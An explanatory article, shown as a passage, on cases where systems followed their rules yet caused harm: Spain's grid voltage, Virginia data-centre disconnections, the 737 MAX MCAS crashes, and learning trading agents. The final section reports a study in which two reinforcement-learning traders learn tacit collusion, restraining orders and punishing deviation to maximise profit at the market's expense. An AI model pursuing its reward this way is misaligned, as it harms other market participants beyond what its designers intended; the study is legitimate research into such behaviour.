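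The evidence is against that theory. NREL, an American national laboratory, gives Spain's reported inertia as 2.3 seconds, above the European minimum of 2 seconds. The figure is roughly how long the energy stored in the spinning generators could replace their full output. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe. Inertia slows a fall in frequency but does not absorb reactive power.

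Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, went further in October 2025, saying that Spain's growing reliance on renewables had played no role, according to The Sun (Malaysia). His claim appears to conflict with the final report. Renewable plants running at a fixed power factor helped raise the voltage, and a high share of wind and solar left fewer conventional generators running to hold it down.

Renewable energy does not have to cause either problem. Inverters can respond to voltage within tens to hundreds of milliseconds if their owners configure them to. Spain had added renewable plants faster than it had updated the rules for controlling its grid. Portugal already required such plants to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problems of its own before the collapse in Spain.

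### The panel's recommendations and what Spain has changed

The panel's recommendations are not binding, and most would close a particular specification gap. Wherever possible, wind and solar plants should respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor. Shunt reactors should switch automatically, and Spain should keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV. The panel also wants grid operators to check the settings of plants' protective relays and to investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation, since these may reveal a bad setting without causing a blackout. Emergency schemes should respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as to low frequency.

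Simulations by the panel suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Operators would still need to know where those reserves were running short. Albustami and Taha propose software that predicts which relays would trip after a given event and looks for a fast way to prevent those trips. In tests on simulated grids, including one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, their method identified every event that led to a second trip within the period it examined. Real operators would have less information than was available in these tests, because they often don't know the voltages or relay settings inside other companies' plants. The software can flag plants with insufficient data, but someone still has to obtain the missing data.

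Spain began to change its rules before the panel published its report. The CNMC reformed the voltage control service so that more kinds of plant could take part by following Red Eléctrica's instructions in real time. This arrangement started on 17 March 2026. By late October the operator had approved 15 GW of renewable capacity for the service, out of a possible 32.5 GW (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). Approved plants have passed the technical tests but do not necessarily control voltage all the time.

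In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has relied more on gas-fired power stations to keep the grid stable. Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026) puts the cost to wind and solar producers at €120 million. The same outlet's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that the CNMC cut the operator's performance payment for 2025 by 84 per cent, partly because of its heavier use of gas. Acosta notes that the operator has recently needed fewer gas plants to deal with voltage problems as more renewable plants have joined the new service.

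## Data centres disconnecting from the Virginia grid, 2024 to 2026

Losing customers can disrupt a grid, just as losing power stations can. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW), more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Utility equipment had correctly dealt with a fault on a nearby power line, and the data centres' own equipment had protected their computers as intended. Similar events followed in February 2025 and July 2026. None caused a blackout, but the first is an unusually clear case of equipment working as designed and producing a bad result, because nobody has found that any of the protective equipment malfunctioned or broke a rule.

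These events are large because many data centres share one area. According to Blackwell (2026), who directs the data-centre business of the local utility, Dominion Energy, the company serves the largest data-centre market in the world, where demand peaked at 4,000 MW in 2025.

### How a data centre protects its computers

Computers can crash if their voltage drops for even a fraction of a second. Data centres therefore have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which take over as soon as the grid voltage falls too low. Most use batteries, which can power the computers through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator starts. If the grid recovers within milliseconds, a battery UPS normally moves the computers back to grid power soon afterwards.

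Another type uses a spinning flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the main account of the July 2024 event, explains that staff typically have to reconnect these systems to the grid by hand. The same voltage dip can therefore disconnect one data centre for moments and another for hours.

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. When the voltage dips, a data centre with a good uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can switch to backup power and keep its computers running, so the dip causes its owner no trouble. But the grid operator may suddenly lose a customer that was using as much power as a small city.

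Some data centres in Virginia also had equipment that counted voltage dips. Typically, if it detected three dips within one minute, it switched the data centre to backup power until someone reconnected it manually. This is a reasonable precaution for a single building, because repeated dips suggest a problem with the grid supply and batteries can't carry the load for long.

### Why a power line reconnects itself

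Many faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning, for example, can make current jump across an insulator, but the arc dies out once relays disconnect the line. Utilities therefore use automatic reclosing, which reconnects the line after a short wait. If the fault has gone, customers get power back without anyone visiting the line.

If the fault is still there, reconnecting the line causes another short circuit. Voltage drops across the surrounding area until the relays disconnect the line again, usually within a few hundredths of a second. The control may reconnect the line several times before leaving it switched off. Most customers notice only a few flickers, which are less disruptive than a longer outage.

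### Six dips on 10 July 2024

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester (a device that diverts lightning surges to the ground) failed on a 230 kV line and left a permanent short circuit. The utility had set the equipment at each end of the line to try reconnecting it three times. The two ends made their first attempt together and the later ones separately, so the voltage dipped six times, once at the original fault and once at each of the five reconnections.

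NERC published the time of each dip, which makes it possible to apply the three-in-a-minute rule to the whole sequence.

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after first dip | Length (milliseconds) | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrester fails | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reconnect | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | End A, second attempt | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | End B, second attempt | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
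| 5 | End A, third attempt | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | End B, third attempt | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during the dips, which together lasted about a third of a second. The relays cleared all six faults properly.

At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Utility equipment disconnected none of the 1,500 MW lost that day. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the data centres' counting rule. It does not break down the remaining 240 MW or so, though some may have come from flywheel systems, which switch to their own power at the first dip.

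Losing so much demand left the grid with too much generation. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles per second and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators switched off capacitors to bring it down.

### Two sensible rules that nobody compared

Either the utility or the data centres could have prevented most of the loss by changing one setting. If the utility had allowed only one reclosing attempt, the data centres would have counted two dips and stayed on the grid. They would also have stayed on if they had been set to disconnect after five dips in a minute, because the count never went above four. More reliable relays or batteries would have made no difference. Both changes have drawbacks, since fewer reclosing attempts mean more long outages and a higher dip limit exposes computers to more dips.

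The specification gap was therefore between the two rules. The utility's rule did not account for customers who count dips, and the data centres' rule did not account for the pattern of dips that ordinary reclosing produces when a fault is permanent. In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, calls them "two protection schemes that were never coordinated with each other".

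Engineers routinely coordinate the relays in a utility's network so that the one nearest a fault acts first. The thousands of UPSs in Virginia were not coordinated in this way. Companies had also reused their data centre designs across campuses, so a voltage dip that made one data centre disconnect was likely to make many others disconnect too.

The lightning arrester failed, so not all the equipment involved worked as designed. But utilities expect parts like this to fail, and the grid coped with the fault itself. The Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit for power engineers, compares such events with the 2003 blackout, whose generator protection settings it calls "each rational in isolation".

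### February 2025 and July 2026

A second event in Dominion's area, on 17 February 2025, also removed about 1,500 MW of load from the grid, and the third was more than twice as large. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* gives the preliminary findings of Dominion and of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States.

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Relays correctly disconnected the line. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW then switched to backup power. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, as it had in Spain the year before. The high voltage led a second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect.

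This was a cascade with positive feedback, although it stopped quickly. The second wave was about 37 per cent as large as the first, and PJM reported no third. Demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. This net drop of about 3,800 MW is slightly less than the two waves combined, perhaps because some data centres reconnected quickly. Operators told power stations to generate less and used other equipment to lower the voltage. They brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

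The counting rule may not have been involved this time. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) says only that the likely cause was the data centres' voltage ride-through performance. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thought the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnecting too early. If he is right, the thresholds for a single dip were also unsuitable, and changing the counting rule would not have prevented the largest of the three events.

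Bernabeu said that data centres should not disconnect for a fault that relays clear normally. That is a fair judgement about what the grid needs, but PJM had no rule requiring data centres to stay connected. FERC had raised this omission with PJM in an order of 18 June, about a month before the event, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026).

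### What a larger event could do

High voltage is probably a more immediate danger than high frequency. In 2024, losing 1,500 MW raised the frequency by 0.047 cycles per second. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) proposes that data centres should operate normally at up to 61.2 cycles per second, and the rise was about 4 per cent of the margin between that limit and the normal 60. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and the proposal expects data centres to resume normal consumption only when voltage is within 10 per cent of normal.

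These figures are rough, because voltage may already have been above normal before the fault. But the difference makes sense, because generators across the eastern half of the continent share any imbalance in frequency, while voltage depends mostly on nearby equipment.

In a larger event, some power stations might already be running at their minimum output and unable to reduce it to match the lower demand. The rise in voltage could also make more data centres disconnect and then trip power stations, as rising voltage did in Spain, leaving the grid with too little generation instead of too much. Automatic load shedding might then cut off ordinary customers, which would tend to raise the voltage further.

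The data centres could also cause a problem when they reconnect, because power stations might not be able to increase their output quickly enough if several thousand megawatts of demand came back at once. NERC therefore wants grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

PJM's descriptions of the July 2026 event vary. In August it reported no significant effect on reliability, but in November *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) described "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". PJM was then asking FERC to approve new rules, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Both accounts can be true if operators handled the event well but would have struggled with a much larger one. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030.

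### South Australia and the first solar inverters

A wind farm setting helped to black out almost all of South Australia on 28 September 2016. A severe storm wrecked transmission lines, and the resulting faults caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. The Australian Energy Market Operator later found that nine wind farms were set to ride through only a limited number of dips in a short period. When they reached that limit, they cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

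The state's main link to Victoria then had to supply the missing power. It overloaded and tripped, and about 850,000 customers lost electricity. The turbines had ridden through the earlier dips, and the market operator had not known about their limit on repeated dips. The wind farms' settings were changed soon afterwards so that the same number of dips would not cause the same loss of generation.

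The storm damage makes this a less clear-cut example than Virginia, where the physical fault was minor. The wind farms also cut supply, whereas the data centres cut demand. The July 2026 disconnection in Virginia involved about eight times as much power but caused no blackout, largely because Virginia belongs to a much bigger grid with many connections to its neighbours.

Solar plants had caused a similar problem in the United States. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines. Relays cleared the faults normally, but nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation dropped out because many of the plants' inverters were set to stop too readily. PJM and its members approved ride-through guidelines for inverters in 2019, but these were voluntary.

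FERC ordered mandatory standards for inverters in 2023 and approved one on ride-through in July 2025, nine years after the California fire. In August 2026, Texas RE, which oversees reliability on the Texas grid, still listed a fourth group of standards as being drafted.

### New rules for large computing sites

NERC published its review of the first Virginia event in January 2025 and advised utilities to consider data centres when setting their reclosing controls. It issued a Level 2 alert, which makes recommendations to the industry, in September 2025. On 4 May 2026, it issued a rarer Level 3 alert, which calls for essential actions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) lists the actions, which include studying the effects of computing sites at least once a year and installing fault recorders. NERC addressed the alert to grid companies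 because its standards did not apply to data centres.

NERC (2026) lists a series of similar events in Texas since 2023, mostly at cryptocurrency mines. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, moved faster, proposing a ride-through rule in November 2025 that took effect on 1 August 2026. Sites may use less power during a voltage dip, but they must return to more than 90 per cent of their earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A data centre that switched to backup power for hours after a dip covered by the rule would break it.

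The Texas rule has large exemptions. It exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed connection agreements by then. The part of the rule covering dips to between 50 and 80 per cent of normal voltage will not be fully enforced until 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that the first sites built to the rule prove that regulation need not slow development, but those sites had not yet started operating. Cooper also runs a company that develops power infrastructure.

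On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

NERC met the first deadline early. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would cover computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or above. NERC had earlier proposed registering sites of 20 MW or more. It submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

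These first standards cover areas such as connection studies, data sharing and the coordination of protective equipment. They set no minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to address in 2027. Henry (2026) explains in *Large Load Risk* that a NERC working group has recommended the Texas rule as a starting point.

Virginia may get a ride-through rule sooner, because on 16 November PJM asked FERC to approve one that would start on 16 January 2027. Unlike the Texas rule, it would cover existing sites and give them a year to comply. This matters in Virginia because the data centres that disconnected are already there. PJM says its rule would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed it.

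Dominion's own requirement addresses the 2024 event more directly. Large new customers must show that they can ride through at least six reclosing attempts lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds each. The six dips on 10 July 2024 lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds.

### The data-centre owners' case

Owners have good reasons to disconnect early. Savalia points out that switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its computers can be very expensive. Staying connected for longer also lets a disturbance reach further into the building and leaves less room for error if the voltage doesn't recover. Designers chose cautious settings when the industry was too small to affect the grid.

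Compliance also costs money. Owners may have to install fault recorders, share their protection settings and test the site by raising and lowering its voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are running. Some changes need only new settings, but others depend on UPS software that its makers never meant customers to adjust, or on redesigns that take years. Savalia acknowledges that some existing sites can't yet ride through these disturbances, so PJM's one-year deadline could be difficult for them to meet.

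These costs are a reason to allow time and help older sites adapt. They are a weaker reason to leave the settings alone, because disconnecting early benefits the owner while everyone else on the grid bears the risk. Savalia, despite working for one of the largest data-centre owners, wants the industry to abandon counting rules that keep sites off the grid for hours. In return, he wants utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, since an owner can't choose a compatible setting without knowing how often the utility will try to reconnect the line.

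## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

A single software function on the Boeing 737 MAX, acting on false readings from one sensor, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

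The official accident reports are the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, and the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. Two American documents explain most of the design history. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* in September 2019, and the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation.

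### Trim and the reason for MCAS

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the air flowing towards it. Lift grows with this angle up to a point. Beyond that point, the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing lift and starting to fall. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. A small sensor on each side of the 737's nose measures the angle.

Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail called elevators. They also trim the aircraft by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the larger tail surface that carries the elevators, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabiliser moves too far in the wrong direction, the elevators may be too weak to make up for it.

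Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new, larger engines further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack, the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further. In one required test, a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled, which Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules did not allow. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically trims the nose down.

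### The rule MCAS followed

The original version worked as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the pilots had fully retracted the flaps, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed.
2. It read the angle of attack from one of the two sensors, switching to the other on the next flight, and compared it with a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
3. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds.
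4. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they finished trimming, MCAS started again.

With a working sensor, this process ends by itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and the reading drops. But a false reading can stay above the threshold whatever the aircraft does. If it does, MCAS pushes the nose down again five seconds after each correction by the pilots.

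Small shortfalls in the pilots' corrections add up. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots move it back by only 2 degrees, it is 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations, even though the pilots responded every time. According to the House committee, Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without correction, the control column became "too heavy" to move.

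### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished left sensor to the aircraft. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

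The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The next crew therefore took off without knowing what had gone wrong or how their colleagues had dealt with it.

On the morning of 29 October, the left sensor's reading was still about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker started during take-off, and the captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected the trim, but MCAS activated again about five seconds later. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The NTSB reports that the crew countered each activation but did not fully correct the last few.

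### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the MAX's flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. The order did not name MCAS. Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines three days later.

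Shortly after flight 302 left the ground, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain corrected only part of the movement, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again. The captain fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

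The pilots discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim they needed to correct the stabiliser quickly. They had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim commands that moved the stabiliser, which suggests that the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) gives the time of the accident as 05:44 UTC (8:44 a.m. local time).

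### The failed sensor and the working software

In both crashes, an angle-of-attack sensor failed, with an error of 20 degrees in one and 59 degrees in the other, outside any reasonable specification. But MCAS followed its activation rule. Given the readings from either flight, with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, it would again trim the nose down.

However, Boeing's design requirements also stated that MCAS should have no "objectionable interaction" with the pilots' control of the aircraft and should not interfere with recovery from a dive. The House committee concludes that MCAS violated both requirements in both accidents. At a hearing in 2019, Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft acknowledged that MCAS had caused a dive that the crews could not recover from when they did not trim it out as Boeing had assumed they would.

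MCAS therefore operated as designed only in the sense that it followed its detailed logic. The specification gap was between that logic and Boeing's broader requirements, because the logic gave MCAS no way to detect that its sensor was wrong. Some Boeing engineers misunderstood this. When one asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately.

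Unlike MCAS, the alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work as specified. Every MAX was supposed to have it, but the software tied it to an optional display, so more than 80 per cent of the aircraft lacked a working alert. Boeing identified the problem in 2017, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped pilots work out why so many instruments were giving strange readings.

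### How Boeing concluded that one sensor was enough

Aircraft makers rate each possible malfunction as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rating requires stronger protection. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, a rating too low to require a second sensor.

That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning or the column growing heavier and correct the trim at once. If the movement continued, they were supposed to recognise a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the trim motor does not stop, and use the cutout switches. FAA guidance presumed that pilots could recognise and deal with such a fault within four seconds. MCAS would move the stabiliser about one degree in that time, and the full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds.

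Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The NTSB found that these tests left out the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not experience the resulting stick shaker or speed and altitude warnings. The pilots on the accident flights faced several seemingly unrelated problems instead of the one clear problem in the tests. An international panel of aviation regulators also found no studies to support the FAA's figures for how quickly pilots respond.

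In a simulator session in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Another pilot, working with a colleague, responded in about four seconds. The session simulated a tight turn and took place years before Boeing expanded MCAS, so it did not reproduce the conditions of the crashes, but it showed that a professional test pilot could miss the four-second target by a wide margin. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

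MCAS became much more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it to operate only at high speeds and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Pilots assessed the new version in a simulator, and Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged.

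Boeing's engineers had noticed both of the weaknesses that later contributed to the crashes. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim, and an engineer remarked that a pilot who fought it could end up in "a large mistrim". At a review meeting that month, Boeing considered false readings but decided against a redesign because, according to the meeting notes, other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also respond to the failure, and MCAS was small in comparison. Those other responses later made it harder for the crews to diagnose the problem.

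### What Boeing told pilots and regulators

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes from a 2013 meeting record Boeing employees' concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim function.

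On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the MAX's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew. The project's chief engineer, who had approved the design, told the committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

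Boeing replied that it had not hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly described it to regulators and customers as new. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, said the manuals were meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with system details. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's account of the design decisions is harder to dismiss than its judgements about motives, because the account relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and minutes. The committee says it is difficult to know whether Boeing intended to deceive anyone.

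The FAA also contributed to the failure. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and separate groups of FAA staff had received information about MCAS in fragments. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no violation of the rules. If that finding is correct, the certification rules also had a specification gap, because an aircraft could comply with them and still depend on one unreliable sensor and a very quick response from its pilots.

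### Pilots, maintenance and responsibility

Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing maintained the pilots should have diagnosed the problem quickly and used a longstanding procedure. The best evidence for this view is the Lion Air flight to Jakarta, whose crew used that procedure and survived. But a third pilot helped them, and they too went through several activations before using the switches.

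Indonesia's investigators spread responsibility more widely. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in their report. They told victims' families that weaknesses in the crew's communication and manual flying had contributed, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that they also thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after its earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from the maintenance logs for the month of the crash. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, however, said the report confirmed Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design and the FAA's inadequate oversight (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed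 for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

The Ethiopian report lists only MCAS as the probable cause. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB and its French counterpart took the unusual step of publishing separate comments on the report. The NTSB (2023) disputed several findings and said the report should have covered human performance more fully. That criticism has some basis, because the crew already had the FAA's instruction to leave the cutout switches set to cutout.

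Inexperience is a weak explanation for the actions of three of the four pilots. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, his first officer more than 4,200, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain more than 5,500. The Ethiopian Airlines first officer had only 207, and his captain had reportedly never trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

Good maintenance could well have prevented the Lion Air crash, but it is less clear that it would have prevented the Ethiopian one, because that aircraft had no known technical problems before take-off. Better flying might have saved either aircraft. But Boeing had justified relying on a single sensor by assuming that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, and the crews on all three flights did not respond as it had assumed. Even if some of them made mistakes, the design was unsafe because it left so little room for error.

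The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA about this assumption, and its chairman stressed that they did not include an analysis of the accident pilots' actions. The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert a failure could produce, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for predicting how pilots respond, and to require cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

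### The redesign

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing cited the tanker's record to regulators as sufficient evidence for the MAX, even though the two versions differed in important ways. The changes to the MAX that Boeing described in October 2019 brought its MCAS closer to the tanker's version.

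| | KC-46 tanker | Original MAX | Redesigned MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | One at a time, without repeats | Repeated while the reading stays high | One in response to a false reading |
| Nose-down movement | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Limited so that the pilot can always override it with the column |

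MCAS now stays off when the two sensors disagree, even though comparing them can't show which one is wrong. Staying off is safer because the aircraft rarely needs MCAS and the pilots can fly without it. The sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so this check alone should have kept MCAS off in both accidents. The other two changes limit the damage if the check fails. None of the three changes stops a faulty sensor from setting off the stick shaker and other misleading warnings, so pilots still need training for that situation.

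The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a worldwide grounding of about 20 months. In the next four years, no MAX crashed because of MCAS, whereas two had in the first 22 months of service. Pilots now also train on MCAS, so the effect of the new software can't be separated from that of better-informed crews.

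## Trading agents that learn their own strategies

Boeing's engineers wrote down the rule that MCAS followed, so investigators could compare the software's behaviour with it. Some newer trading programs have no written rule to check because they learn their strategies during training, through a method called reinforcement learning. Their designers choose the learning method and a reward, such as trading profit. The program then tries different actions, records what each one earns and increasingly repeats those that earned the most.

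Engineers learn less from bench-testing such a program. They can freeze it after training, feed it the inputs from the day of an accident and confirm that it responds the same way, but this shows only that it ran as coded. If the reward is the only specification, a program that profits by harming the market still meets it. The specification gap consists of everything the designers left out of the reward.

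### A simulated market with two learning traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading agents could learn to hold back from competing with each other. In each period of their simulation, participants trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, which pays out its true value at the end of the period. There are four kinds of participant:

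- Learning agents, two in the main experiments, know the true value before they trade.
- Random traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the value.
- Contrarian investors ignore news about the value and buy more as the price falls further below its long-run average.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and random traders, and sets a price that limits both its holdings and its pricing errors.

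The agents have a reason to limit their buying because it raises the price they pay. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than average, and every thousand units the agents buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 units. The price rises by $8, which leaves a profit of $4 a unit, or $16,000 each. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise by $6 and each would make $18,000. But one of them could then buy 4,000 and make $20,000, leaving the other with $15,000. Because of this incentive to buy more, both normally end up buying 4,000.

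Each agent used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of scores. The agent could choose among 15 order sizes, and it identified its situation by the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. That gives 3,100 situations and 46,500 scores. After each trade, the agent updated one score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

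The last term accounts for how a trade affects later opportunities. The agents began by choosing orders at random and gradually shifted to those with the highest scores. They could not communicate and had no information about whom they were trading against. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate runs. Each run continued until the agents' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

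### Restraint enforced by punishment

When there were many contrarian investors and little random trading, the agents learned to place small orders and to punish larger ones. They could do this because each agent could infer from the previous price roughly how much the other had traded.

Large orders scored well early on, when the other agent was still trading at random. Once both agents favoured large orders, profits fell and so did those scores. Small orders eventually scored better after a mild price movement. They also produced another mild movement, so the same situation kept recurring and their scores rose further. After a strong price movement, large orders still scored best.

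Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. It made extra profit at the other's expense. In the next period both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual, before gradually returning to small orders. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, the extra profit from restraint disappeared. This is good evidence that the agents used the price to respond to each other, although nobody had programmed them to.

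### Restraint learned by mistake

When random trading was heavy or contrarian investors were few, the agents could infer too little from the price for punishment to work. They still held back, but the cause was a bias in how they learned.

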